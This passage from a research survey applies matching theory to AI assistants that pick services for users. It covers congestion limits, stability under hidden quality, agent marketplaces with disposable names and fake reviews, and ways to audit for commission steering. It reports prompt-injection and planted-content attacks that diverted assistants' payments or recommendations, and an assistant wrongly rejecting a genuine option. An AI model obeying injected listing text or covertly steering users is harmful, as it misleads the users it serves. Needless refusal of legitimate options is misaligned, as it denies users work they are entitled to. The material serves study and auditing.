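| Most likely dates, no limit | 0.1231 | 0.0579 | 5.1% | 8.6% |
| CoupLink's existing rule | 0.1182 | 0.0584 | 4.9% | 8.6% |
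| At most 140 men see each woman | 0.1033 | 0.0605 | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| At most 1.5 expected dates per woman | 0.0928 | 0.0623 | 4.0% | 9.3% |

Compared with the existing rule, the limit on expected dates raised effective dates by about 7% but cut total dates by about a fifth. It also made men less likely to get any date. Whether this is an improvement depends a lot on how much a date with a busy woman is worth. The random choice of one date is a simplification, but some evidence supports discounting dates with busy women. The 0.1% of women with the most exposure exchanged messages after a date about a third as often as other women.

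In January 2026, CoupLink used the new rule in Kanto for two weeks and kept the old one in the regions around Osaka and Nagoya. Women in Kanto received more likes, but the changes in effective dates and in the chance of a date were too small to distinguish from zero. Messages may have fallen slightly. Effective dates rose by a statistically significant amount when the researchers left out the top 0.1% of daily observations of women, but those observations were of the women whose exposure the limit was meant to reduce. The researchers treat the significance tests as suggestive because there was only one treated area and one comparison area. CoupLink didn't tell users which rule was running, so a man couldn't know that the app had held back a woman who would probably have replied.

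### Showing doctors more jobs

*Exposure Design for Two-Sided Platforms* (Ikegami, 2026) studied a Japanese platform for doctors' short-term jobs, such as night shifts, and found that the problem there was too little exposure. The data cover 1,132 doctors and 2,446 posts in December 2024. Of 3,898 introductions, 1,358 led to a contract. When doctors found a post themselves, they accepted it 98% of the time and the employer accepted them 41%. When the platform's agents proposed a doctor, the employer accepted 98% of the time and the doctor 31%.

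Ikegami estimated both sides' preferences and computed the exposure rule that would maximise *long-run user value*, the total value to everyone of staying on the platform and waiting for later offers. Making the best matches as fast as possible doesn't maximise this, because it leaves worse prospects for everyone still looking.

The value of waiting to a doctor can be expressed as the pay cut that would leave him as choosy as he is now if he had no later offers to wait for. Under the computed rule, which shows each doctor forty posts, the median cut rose from 85% to 99%. The corresponding figure for posts, a pay rise, went from 5% to 23%.

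But most of the gain came from showing doctors more posts. When Ikegami kept the number of posts shown at its estimated actual level, the computed rule did worse than the existing market, with medians of 26% and 1%. It needed about seven times as many exposures to catch up. Ikegami attributes this to people in the existing market seeing only matches that are already attractive enough, so few exposures are wasted. These are simulations, but they are a reason to be cautious about limiting what users see. The CoupLink results are consistent with this, because the best limit there was loose and affected only a few women.

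### Why restricting choice can raise welfare

Restricting choice helps a great deal in some theoretical models. *Designing Approximately Optimal Search on Matching Platforms* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2021) models a platform whose operator decides how often each type of participant meets each type on the other side. When two participants meet, they learn the value of a match, which is the same for both. Either can refuse and keep searching, at the risk of leaving without a match.

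In one of their examples, with numbers filled in, a market has 100 experienced clients, one novice client, one star consultant and 100 ordinary consultants. The table gives the value of each match to the client and to the consultant.

| | Star consultant | Ordinary consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced client | 102 | 1.01 |
| Novice client | 100 | 1 |

If experienced clients can meet the star, each has about one chance in 100 of a match worth 102. That chance is worth 1.02 on average, slightly more than the 1.01 a client would get from an ordinary consultant, so all 100 hold out for the star. One of them succeeds and 99 eventually leave with nothing. The novice gets an ordinary consultant. The clients receive 103 in total, and the consultants also receive 103.

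Now suppose the operator lets experienced clients meet only ordinary consultants, and sends the novice to the star. Everyone finds a match at once, and each side receives 201. Free choice did badly because too many clients were waiting for the star (congestion), and because they refused ordinary consultants in the hope of getting the star (cannibalisation).

The restriction almost doubles the total but lowers the experienced clients' expected value from 1.02 to 1.01. The star would also prefer any of them to the novice, so each of them forms a blocking pair with the star, and the arrangement lasts only while the operator can keep the two sides from meeting. An experienced client who had asked an assistant to act for her could reasonably object, although she loses very little.

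Immorlica and colleagues prove that an operator can always compute meeting rates that achieve at least a quarter of the total value it could reach by dictating every match. Their design divides the market into separate parts, each with only one type of participant on one side, so it can leave people with very little choice. Guaranteeing more than 23/24 of the value of the best design is NP-hard, so probably no fast method exists. The results assume that the operator wants to maximise everyone's total value.

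### Congestion as a pretext

An operator that wanted to maximise commissions could restrict choice in the same way and give the same explanation. If Ben pays a higher commission than Ada, the operator could steer users to Ben by telling them that Ada is in high demand. Users couldn't check this because they can't see Ada's diary.

Some profitable diversions are not steering, however. *Dynamic Service Recommendation with Congestion-Dependent Joining* (2026) describes a market with a valuable but slow service and a less valuable one that never has a queue. An operator that keeps recommending the slow service may earn only about half of the best possible revenue, because the queue puts later customers off. It earns more by sending people to the other service while the queue shrinks. The operator profits from this diversion, but the queue is real and customers benefit when it gets shorter.

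To tell congestion management from steering, an auditor would need to know, for each recommendation, how many places each provider had left, how often it was turning people away, how well it suited the user, and what the operator stood to gain from it. If the operator is only managing congestion, it sends nobody away from Ada while she has plenty of time. When she is busy, the share of users it sends to Ben depends on how busy she is and how well he suits them, not on his commission. If that share rises with Ben's commission while everything else stays the same, the operator is steering.

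The comparison between commissions and recommendations has to hold the number of free places fixed. Providers with empty places have good reason to offer higher commissions, so even an honest rule will tend to send diverted users to providers that pay well. A simple correlation would therefore make an honest operator appear to be steering users for commission.

The auditor should also check the caps. Chiang and colleagues required programmes to admit 80% of High-chance applicants in their simulations and 95% in the trial. Both figures are defensible, but the higher one means fewer recommendations. An operator could set stricter caps for providers that pay it less, and then follow every cap exactly. This would be harder if the operator had to set all its caps in advance by one formula, based on past bookings and acceptance rates.

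Providers hold some of the evidence. Ada knows which days she had free. If the assistant told people on those days that she was fully booked, its explanation was false.

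## Stability when users cannot judge the services

The definition of a blocking pair assumes that a user knows which provider she prefers. But people often ask an assistant to choose because they can't judge the providers themselves. Whether such a user would leave her provider for one she has never tried depends on what she believes about the new one, so a definition of stability has to specify which beliefs to consider.

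For example, Rosa's assistant orders her groceries every Friday from shop B, which is worth $5 a week to her after paying the bill. Shop A has an open delivery slot. It delivers on time nine weeks in ten if it is good and three weeks in ten if it is bad. An on-time delivery from A is worth $9 to Rosa and a late one leaves her $1 worse off, so on average a good A is worth $8 a week to her and a bad A $2. A knows whether it is good or bad, but Rosa doesn't. A earns $2 from each delivery either way, so it wants her as a customer even if it is bad.

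Suppose A is good. If Rosa knew this, she and A would be a blocking pair. But she can't learn it from A's interest in her, because a bad A would be just as interested.

### What a provider's willingness reveals

*Stable Matching With Incomplete Information* (Liu, Mailath and colleagues, 2014) defines stability for such cases. Its model matches firms with workers of unknown quality. Here, the firms correspond to users and the workers to providers. Each user knows her own provider's quality, and everyone can see who is matched with whom and at what price.

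Let *w* be the true list of every provider's quality, and let Σ be the set of outcomes still under consideration, where an outcome is a matching with its prices and a list of qualities. A user and a provider block an outcome if, at some price, the provider would gain from switching to her and she would gain under every list *w*′ that meets three conditions:

1. The current matching and prices, combined with *w*′, are still in Σ.
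2. *w*′ agrees with what she has seen of her own provider.
3. The provider would also want to switch if *w*′ were true.

The third condition covers what the user can infer from the provider's willingness to switch. In Rosa's case, A's willingness doesn't rule out that A is bad. If A is bad, switching would cut her payoff from $5 to $2, so she and A don't block her match with B, and that match is stable even when A is good. A discount would not help, because a bad provider could afford any discount that a good one could. Even if a bad A gave up its whole $2, Rosa would get only $4, less than the $5 she gets from B.

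The first condition matters because the definition is applied repeatedly. Σ starts as the set of all outcomes in which nobody would rather be unmatched. We remove the outcomes that someone blocks, which leaves fewer possibilities for users to worry about, and then check for blocks again. The outcomes that are never removed are stable.

A second round can change the answer. Suppose Carl has A's slot, although A would rather deliver to Rosa, who lives nearer. Carl knows how reliable A is, and everyone knows that shop C, which has a free slot, is worth $3 a week to either customer. If A were bad, Carl would be getting $2 and would switch to C, so the first round removes the outcome in which A is bad. In the second round, Rosa can conclude that A is good because Carl has stayed, and she and A block the matching. Liu and colleagues imagine people watching the same matching persist and drawing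 a further inference each time. But users of an assistant rarely see each other's matches, so Rosa would probably not know about Carl.

The outcome counts as stable because an observer who doesn't know Rosa's beliefs can't be certain that she will object. The definition doesn't assume that she expects the worst. If she thought A had a 60% chance of being good, it would be worth $5.60 to her on average and she would switch. In a later survey, Liu warns against reading the definition as worst-case reasoning and describes a narrower version that starts from stated beliefs. Under that version, Rosa stays with B only if she thinks A is more likely to be bad than good.

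### A guarantee that only a good shop can afford

Now suppose A promises Rosa $4 for every late delivery. A good A would pay this one week in ten, or 40 cents a week on average, leaving $1.60 of its $2. A bad A would pay seven weeks in ten, or $2.80 a week on average, and lose 80 cents a week. Only a good A would make the offer, so the third condition now rules out the list on which A is bad. Rosa expects $8.40 a week, and she and A block.

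Rosa switches because of what she learns about A from the offer, not because of the payout itself. A bad A's deliveries and payouts together would be worth $4.80 to her, less than she gets from B. The offer persuades her only if a bad A would expect to have to pay and she hears about the guarantee. If her assistant leaves the guarantee out of its summary, she stays with B.

A price can sometimes serve the same purpose. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a firm doesn't know whether a worker's quality is 3 or 1. It offers him a wage of 1, although he now earns 3 at a weaker firm. Workers also benefit from the job itself, and better workers benefit more from a better firm. Counting both the wage and this benefit, the move would raise a quality-3 worker's total from 6 to 7 and lower a quality-1 worker's from 4 to 3. Only the better worker would accept the pay cut, so the firm can safely hire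 him if he does.

### More outcomes that nobody contests

Liu and colleagues prove that a stable outcome always exists, and that every outcome that would be stable under full information is also stable here. If a provider wants to switch under the true list *w*, then *w* meets the three conditions, so the user must also gain under *w*, and the two form an ordinary blocking pair. An outcome with no ordinary blocking pairs therefore survives every round.

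The converse is false, as Rosa's match with B shows. When users know less, there are more outcomes that nobody is sure to contest, so an operator has more to choose from. Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno found that large random markets with unequal numbers of participants on the two sides have essentially one stable matching, but participants in those markets know their own preferences. If users can't judge the providers, the operator of such a market may have many stable outcomes to choose from, including some that are bad for users and profitable for the operator.

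Good providers can also suffer when users can't judge quality. In another example from Liu and colleagues, identical firms pay two equally good workers 2 and 4. The worker paid 2 can't take the other's job by offering to work for less than 4, because any wage he would accept would also attract a worse worker.

How much the set of stable outcomes grows depends on prices. Liu and colleagues show that every stable outcome still maximises total value when prices are flexible and better users and better providers gain more from each other. Dimitrov and Majumdar (2025) remove payments in *Incomplete Information and Matching of Likes* and find that virtually any matching is then stable. Stability can still depend on what the matchmaker publishes. In their model, workers report their quality and the matchmaker pairs the best reported worker with the best firm, the second best with the second, and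 so on. A firm may discover that its worker is worse than reported. If it sees only the matching, it can't tell whether anyone else is better. If it also sees the reports of workers ranked below its own, it can identify a better one who would gladly move, and the two can block the matching. An operator can prevent such blocks by publishing less.

Rosa could also try A. Suppose she thinks it has a 40% chance of being good, which makes a delivery worth $4.40 on average. A trial week would then cost her 60 cents compared with B. If the delivery came on time, she would raise her estimate to two in three, and A would be worth $6 a week. Mishra (2025), in *Information-Credible Stability in Matching with Incomplete Information*, builds such tests into the definition of stability and shows that a free and perfect test restores the stability that full information would give. Ignorance should therefore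 matter less for weekly groceries, which are easy to try, than for a surgeon or a wedding venue. Ignorance should also last longer when the assistant never mentions the alternative.

Some users never find out how good their provider is. Someone who follows legal advice, for example, may not learn whether it was sound, so even her choice between her lawyer and no lawyer depends on her beliefs about the lawyer. Liu extends the definition of stability to this case, but it is an open question whether the results about efficient matching still hold.

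### Slight uncertainty about other people's preferences

Users may know exactly what each provider is worth to them but not know whom the providers prefer. According to Liu's survey, this ignorance doesn't change which matchings are stable under the version with stated beliefs. But it can change the lists that people submit.

Fernandez, Rudov and Yariv (2021), in *Centralized Matching with Incomplete Information*, show that a very small amount of incomplete information can overturn standard results about deferred acceptance. One of their examples, put in terms of users and providers, starts with *n* of each and only one stable matching. The providers propose. Then one more user and one more provider join. Two users, Vera and Will, now share a favourite provider and don't know which of them it prefers. Nothing else is uncertain, and there is still only one stable matching.

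Honest lists are an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing her own list alone, and they produce the stable matching. But in another equilibrium, Vera and Will both leave the new provider off their lists, although each would rather have it than nothing. The new provider then proposes to a third user, who drops the provider she was holding. That provider displaces another, and the chain continues until the provider Vera and Will both like best becomes free. It goes to whichever of them it prefers, and the other gets something worse than the new provider. The chain would not have started if either had accepted the new provider, so both prefer to risk the worse outcome for a chance at their favourite.

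The result is unstable because the loser and the new provider would rather be matched with each other. In this case the instability helps users, who usually do worse when providers propose. Their matches improve by about *n*/2 places on their lists on average.

Different equilibria can also leave different people unmatched, whereas under complete information every stable matching leaves the same people unmatched. Fernandez and colleagues therefore point out that choosing the equilibrium can influence who gets matched. Strangers would have trouble coordinating on Vera and Will's equilibrium, but an assistant that writes both their lists could do it easily. Letting users propose does not always solve the problem, because providers may be the uninformed side. The problem disappears if all the proposers rank the other side in the same order, because the stable outcome is then the only equilibrium.

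Liu and colleagues' result about uncertainty over quality is more reassuring. If the possible qualities are all close to the true ones, payoffs in any stable outcome are close to what they could be under full information. This is compatible with Fernandez and colleagues' result because that result is about the lists people submit before matching, while Liu and colleagues study which matchings last once formed.

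### Learning a stable market from feedback

Operators may also have to discover what matches are worth. *Learning Equilibria in Matching Markets from Bandit Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Wei and colleagues, 2021) models a platform that learns this over repeated rounds. In each round, the platform matches the customers and providers who arrive, sets the payments between them, and receives noisy feedback on the matches. The outcome may not be exactly stable while the platform is still learning, so the platform needs a measure of how far it is from stability.

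Their measure is called Subset Instability. For any group *S* of participants, let *V*(*S*) be the highest total value they could create by matching only among themselves. Let *u*ₐ be the value that participant *a* gets from the current match, and *τ*ₐ the payment *a* receives, which is negative if *a* pays. Then

Subset Instability = max over all groups *S* of [ *V*(*S*) − Σ (*u*ₐ + *τ*ₐ) ],

where the sum runs over the members of *S*. It is zero exactly when the outcome is stable.

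In an example from Jagadeesan and colleagues, Charlene can hire Percy, whose work is worth 9 to her and costs him 5, or Quinn, whose work is worth 12 to her and costs Quinn 10. The platform overestimates the value of hiring Quinn and matches the two at a price of 11. Charlene and Quinn each gain 1, and Percy gets nothing. Charlene and Percy could gain 4 together but now gain only 1 in total, so Subset Instability is 3. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that Subset Instability always equals the smallest total subsidy that would keep everyone from wanting to leave. Here the platform could pay Charlene 2 and Percy 1.

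The platform learns optimistically. It keeps a range of plausible values for each possible match, acts as if every value were at the top of its range, and picks an outcome that would be stable if this were true. Pairs it keeps apart can't be worth more together than it assumed, so any instability must arise because the matches it made are worth less than it assumed. Feedback on those same matches then narrows the ranges that caused the mistake. Total instability grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. Learning is slow in a large market if everyone's tastes are unrelated, and much faster if people fall into a few types.

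The platform can eventually charge people instead of subsidising them if finding an alternative costs them something. Charlene and Percy, for example, would no longer gain by leaving if searching cost them 1.5 each, because their combined cost would equal the gap of 3. An operator could therefore profit from making alternatives harder to find, as well as from making better matches.

### When the platform also shapes beliefs

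The proof that Subset Instability equals the subsidy uses one set of values for both. If users act on mistaken beliefs, there are two figures to calculate, one at the true values and one at the values users believe. Suppose A is good, but Rosa is convinced that it is bad. At the true values, she and A could share $10 a week, counting A's $2 profit, and they now have $5 between them, so Subset Instability is $5. At the values Rosa believes, they could share only $4, less than the $5 they have now, so the figure is zero and the operator can keep her without paying a subsidy.

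Jagadeesan and colleagues interpret the subsidy as what a platform would have to pay to keep its users if a competitor knew everyone's true values. The $5 figure therefore measures how exposed the operator would be to a well-informed rival assistant that could convince Rosa that A is good. The figure calculated from her beliefs measures what it costs to keep her today. An operator can reduce that cost by finding her a better shop or by making her more pessimistic about the others. An operator with its own aims might do the second deliberately.

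An operator that counts how many users leave could not tell the two apart. Ratings might not help either. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume unbiased feedback, but Rosa may rate B highly because she thinks the alternative is worse. Even an honest rating of B gives no information about A. The researchers' optimistic method would eventually send someone to A if A's range of plausible values were high enough, but an operator that earns more from B has a reason never to send anyone to A. To estimate the $5, an auditor would need to send some users to A and record how often their groceries arrived on time.

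## When the services are AI agents that can misdescribe or copy themselves

Rosa can try a grocer for a week, and if her food arrives late she knows which shop to avoid. Identifying a bad provider is harder when the provider is an AI agent. Suppose Mei's assistant hires an agent to translate a Japanese contract. The assistant reads a description written by the agent's developer, who can also list the agent under several names, run a thousand copies at once, and abandon any name that gets bad reviews.

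### Which premises fail

Matching theory assumes a fixed set of participants, but listing a new agent costs almost nothing, so the set changes all the time. A matching that was stable may have a blocking pair a few hours later.

The theory also treats each name as a separate participant. Suppose five translation agents are equally good and an assistant picks one at random, so each gets a fifth of the work. If one developer lists its agent under five more names, it holds six of the ten listings and gets 60% of the work. The developer can also use the extra names to get around a cap on how often an assistant may recommend each provider. And if Mei leaves a bad agent, she may unknowingly hire it again under another name.

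Capacity is less of a constraint for AI agents, because a developer can usually serve more users by renting more computing power. This should help users, since with unlimited places the only stable matching gives every user her favourite. But if assistants are wrong about which agent is best, no capacity limit will stop them from sending every user to the wrong one.

Short track records undermine the premise that users know their own preferences. In the earlier example, Rosa could infer from another customer staying with a shop that it was good. Users can't learn this way about an agent that appeared last week, because it has no long-standing customers.

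Roth's theorem, that no stable rule makes honesty safe for both sides, is about lies about preferences. An agent that overstates its quality instead changes the user's preference list, which she or her assistant then submits in good faith. Even a rule that made it safe for everyone to report their preferences honestly would not prevent this.

### How assistants find agents today

Many assistants find tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting language models to outside software. Developers publish "servers", programs that each offer one or more tools, and the assistant reads the tools' names and descriptions to decide which to call. Google's Agent2Agent protocol does something similar for agents, which describe themselves on "agent cards". *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that both protocols specify how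 software communicates but leave trust to whoever builds on them.

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports that the official MCP registry grew from 16,548 servers in mid-July 2026 to 24,135 on 22 August, a net gain of about 195 a day. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from a large group that users install on their own machines, and tried to start each one once. Of these, 48.8% started and responded properly, 13.3% needed credentials, and most of the rest failed. Servers that run remotely, now the larger group, may do better, but a listing in the registry is weak evidence that a tool works at all.

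Copies are also hard to spot from their listings. Afsar found no near-identical tool descriptions from different authors, although an earlier study had found a lot of copied code among MCP projects. Afsar could not rule out that people copy the software and reword the description.

Some marketplaces let agents hire each other. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched one in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). Several smaller sites had appeared earlier that year. Salesforce's AgentExchange is also in use, but it mainly offers ready-made components from partner companies, and people still make the decisions.

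The similarly named *Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system, in which teams of agents bid for each task in a real-time auction modelled on online advertising. In its example, three teams bid to arrange a business trip to Beijing, with platform fees of $215, $336 and $365. If the exchange keeps those fees, it has a stake in who wins, just as a hotel-booking assistant does.

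### Reputation when names are disposable

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain. Anyone can list an agent, and anyone except its owner or managers can rate it, but the owner can evade this restriction by using another account. Xiong and colleagues studied the registries on three blockchains from their launch in early 2026 until mid-May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
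|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid reviews once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The standard also provides for independent checks of agents' work, but the researchers found no working registry for them on these blockchains.

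Even genuine reviews may not keep an agent honest if it can start again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that chooses at each point between working honestly and cheating once. Its business depends on its reputation and on the length of the record behind it. If it cheats, it takes part of the value clients have entrusted to it, then restarts with a damaged reputation or a new name.

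Suppose an established agent earns $100 a month. Under a new name it would earn $20 a month for three months and then $100 again, so starting over would cost it $240. If cheating would bring in $150, the agent stays honest. But if it can buy enough fake reviews to establish the new name in one month, starting over costs only $80 and cheating pays. A $100 deposit that the agent forfeits for cheating would raise the cost to $180 and keep it honest.

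In this model, an agent with a better reputation has more to lose, but clients also entrust it with more, so it can take more. Deposits have a drawback too, because they make honest work more expensive.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market in which one dishonest seller ran several of the twelve seller accounts. All its cars were poor, but it advertised them as better. Whenever an account's approval rating fell below 30%, the seller replaced the account with a new one rated 80%. With three accounts, the dishonest seller took less than 5% of revenue. With nine, it took 10–17%, depending on which language model did the buying.

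The buyers therefore avoided most of the bad cars, but they also bought less, as bids fell from about ten per round to six. The dishonest seller's accounts had visibly worse ratings than the honest ones, but the buyers didn't use the ratings consistently. Telling the buyers to be sceptical cut the dishonest seller's share by roughly 30% when that seller had six accounts.

New accounts start with a rating of 80%. If they started lower, replacing an old account with a new one would be less attractive, but honest newcomers would struggle to find their first customers.

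Several proposals try to make extra names useless instead of banning them. *Anduin* (2026) would calculate an agent's reputation from chains of past payments that begin with the buyer's own. A thousand fake accounts could not build a reputation by paying each other unless money from them reached sellers the buyer already deals with. *AgentValve* (2026) would limit how much money buyers can put at risk with a cluster of unproven agents, however many names the cluster contains. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests tying every agent to a person who can hold only one basic credential, so that a reputation system can ignore endorsements that all lead back to the same person. The payment-based schemes would probably disadvantage honest agents that nobody has hired yet.

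### A labour market of AI agents

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) introduces AI-Work, a simulated freelance market. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. Nobody can observe skill directly. Clients see only an agent's reputation for each type of task, which rises or falls with the quality of its past work, with recent work weighted more heavily.

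The platform ranks the bids on each client's behalf. If *q* is an agent's reputation, between 0 and 1, and *x* is its price as a fraction of the client's budget, its score in the main experiments is proportional to

*q*^0.6 × *x*^(−0.4).

An agent with a reputation of 0.9 that asks for the whole budget scores 0.94, which ranks it below an agent with a reputation of 0.6 that asks for half the budget and scores 0.97. The platform adds some random variation and then runs deferred acceptance, in which the jobs propose and each agent can take a limited number of them.

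The resulting matching is the stable one that is best for clients, but only according to these scores. If reputations are wrong, the clients' lists are wrong too. For example, an agent that used fake reviews to raise its reputation from 0.6 to 0.8 could charge 54% more and keep the same score. AI-Work doesn't include fake reviews or name changes. It starts newcomers at about the average reputation for the task, so any agent below the average would gain by re-registering under a new name if it could.

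When clients can't tell good agents from bad ones before hiring, bad agents can win work and good ones can't charge what they are worth. This problem is called *adverse selection*, and Chiu and colleagues build it into their market. Their results show how the form of payment affects the outcome, but not how much clients lose because skill is hidden, since they leave verified skill to future work.

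Under a flat fee, an agent receives its full bid however well it does the job, and poor work hurts it only through its reputation. Under performance-linked pay, it receives its bid multiplied by a quality score between 0 and 1. Suppose two agents each bid $10 for a translation that costs $4 in computing power. With a flat fee, each makes $6. With performance-linked pay, an agent that scores 0.9 makes $5, while one that scores 0.3 loses $1 and would do better not to bid. Performance-linked pay therefore discourages poor performers, like the late-delivery guarantee that only a good grocer could afford.

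In the simulations, performance-linked pay raised average client utility from 0.31 to 0.66, and it helped in every market variant the researchers tried. Agents also trained more on average, but this effect was weaker and depended on the reputation system. Performance-linked pay should be especially useful when agents can discard their names, because bad work lowers their pay at once. But someone has to measure the quality of the work. The simulation does this automatically, whereas Mei can't read Japanese and may not discover a mistake until the contract is in dispute.

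Publishing the previous round's winning prices saved clients money but led agents to train less. Agents undercut each other, and the average winning bid fell from 71% to 61% of the budget.

Copying made the market more unequal. In runs with 100 agents that acted at random, the agents with the best reputations took a larger share of the work when each agent could do more jobs at once. Inequality was lower when there were more types of job. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and close to 1 when one agent gets everything, fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64.

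### Magentic Marketplace

AI-Work uses a formula to choose, while *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) uses language models. It simulates markets in which assistants shop for customers and other agents represent businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. An assistant can search, ask questions, receive proposals and pay. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

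Each customer wants certain items and amenities. A purchase that includes all of them is worth twice the items' average price to her, and one that is missing even one is worth nothing. If a meal costs $10 on average, a customer who buys it for $8 gains $12 if the restaurant has the outdoor seating she asked for and loses $8 if it doesn't.

When given the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. The commercial models did worse when they had to search for themselves, but still better than buying from the cheapest business with the right menu, regardless of amenities. As the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many results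 they saw.

The assistants also strongly preferred the first offer to arrive. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first proposal 60–100% of the time and almost never the third, so a business would gain more by replying faster than by improving its food. Deferred acceptance doesn't reward speed this way, and a marketplace could also avoid the problem by collecting proposals until a deadline and delivering them together.

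The models varied widely in how well they resisted manipulation. Some businesses' descriptions contained false credentials, invented popularity, alarming claims about competitors, or text written to look like instructions to the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but with GPT-4o and two small open models, the fake instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

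All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The design is still useful because the marketplace earns nothing from sales. Bansal and colleagues attribute customers' losses to the agents' mistakes rather than to conflicting incentives, so the losses indicate how badly an assistant can choose when nobody is steering it.

### How far a provider's own words sway the choice

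Other tests confirm that descriptions affect which tools models choose. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that some edits to a tool's description made models use it up to ten times as often. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports that a server with a well-written description was chosen over equivalent servers 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This effect isn't necessarily bad, since a clear description helps an assistant understand what a tool does.

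Empty praise makes AI models more likely to choose a tool, although it should not. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models pairs of listings that differed in one respect. Adding several kinds of praise raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points, at least as much as adding a checkable fact. Praise never led the models to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. But when a tool's numerical limit was too small for the task, the smaller model chose it 51% of the time with praise, up from 16% without.

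Listing order had an even larger effect. When two listings were identical, the models chose the first about 72 percentage points more often than the second. Wang recommends that registries randomise the order, show limits in separate fields and hide sales text from agents. Randomising would be fair to separate providers, but a developer with six of ten listings would still come first 60% of the time.

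Web pages can mislead assistants too. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, planted false material in the search results of 13 models and checked whether the models recommended the product it promoted. The attack's success rate ranged from 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% with Gemini 3 Flash. These rates assume that the false pages have already reached the search results, which would not always happen. Adding sources that appeared independent made the deception more effective, but repeating one source did not. False names are therefore useful on the open web, as in a registry, because they can make one source look like several.

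Suspicion can also lead an assistant to reject genuine options. In a separate test with no planted material, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a real open-source agent project in eight cases out of ten.

### Telling a deceived assistant from a steering operator

Suppose Mei's assistant hires an agent called Swift to translate a contract, although another called Thorough would have done it better. Swift falsely claims to be certified for legal work and pays the assistant's operator a higher commission. Mei gets the same bad translation whether the false claim deceived the assistant or the operator steered it toward the higher commission.

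An auditor can find out by varying the claim and the commission separately. The table gives invented figures for how often the assistant would choose Swift.

| | False claim, higher commission | False claim, equal commissions | True description, higher commission | True description, equal commissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim deceives the assistant | 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| The operator favours higher commissions | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
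| The operator checks claims only when the commission is low | 70% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

In the last row, only Swift's developer lied, but whether the lie worked depended on the operator's gain. If the operator hasn't told users, this is hidden steering. An auditor who tested commissions using only true descriptions would miss it.

Wang's study and Chen and colleagues' study each varied only what the assistant read. Chen and colleagues also ran every request without planted material, which shows what the assistant would have recommended anyway. Neither study varied anyone's commission, so they measure how easily providers can sway an assistant but don't test for steering.

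An outsider usually can't change commissions, so they have to rely on weaker evidence. They can, for example, give the same listings to the same model outside the operator's product. If it still picks Swift, the false claim is probably enough to explain the choice. Comparing different models would be much less informative, because the same false pages often fooled some of the models Chen and colleagues tested and never fooled others.

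The auditor also needs to know what the assistant saw, and in what order. An operator could steer the assistant to Swift by listing it first, since the model prefers the first listing. The model would then pass any test for bias towards commissions. Paid placement inside an agent's tools could work the same way. The model's stated reasons may not help the auditor either, because *BiasBusters* (2025) found in a preliminary look that models often don't explain why they chose a particular tool.

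A developer could test an assistant for hidden steering by listing copies of one agent under two new names, with equivalent descriptions and different commissions, and counting how often the assistant chooses each. The copies are equal in quality, so if the assistant consistently chooses the one with the higher commission, the commission is the likely reason. The operator may, with good reason, forbid duplicate listings, but an auditor could ask for an exception.

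## Recommendation by an informed operator with its own aims

A user who knows that the operator has a stake in her choice can discount its advice. The advice may still help her, and the operator may still profit from giving it. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed how to work out what each of them can gain. In terms of an assistant, their model has four steps:

1. The operator chooses a signalling policy, which is its rule for what to tell users in each state of the world, and commits to following it.
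2. The user learns what the policy is.
3. The operator observes the true state, and the assistant says what the policy prescribes.
4. The user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, and does whatever is then best for her.

The operator never lies about its policy in this model. It influences the user only by choosing how much the assistant's words reveal.

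### What known and hidden steering cost the user

Dana has a parcel to send and can use courier A or courier B. A is the better match for 40% of parcels and B for the other 60%. The better match is worth 1 to Dana and the other is worth 0. The operator knows which courier is better for her parcel, but it earns money only when she picks A, perhaps because A pays a commission.

Without advice, Dana picks B and expects 0.6. If the assistant always named the better courier, she would follow its advice and get 1, and A would carry 40% of her parcels.

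The operator can do better for itself. Suppose the assistant always recommends A when A is better, and also recommends A two-thirds of the time when B is better. It then recommends A for 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 80% of parcels, and half of those recommendations are right. Dana knows this, so when she hears "A", she thinks either courier is equally likely to be better and has no reason to go against the advice. When she hears "B", she can be sure that B is better. Her expected value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, the same as with no advice at all.

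When B is better, the operator can get Dana to pick A at most two times in three. If it recommended A more often than that in those cases, most of its "A" recommendations would be wrong, and she would pick B whatever it said.

Now suppose Dana wrongly believes the advice is honest. The operator's best policy is then to recommend A every time. Dana follows the advice and gets 0.4 on average, although she thinks she is getting 1.

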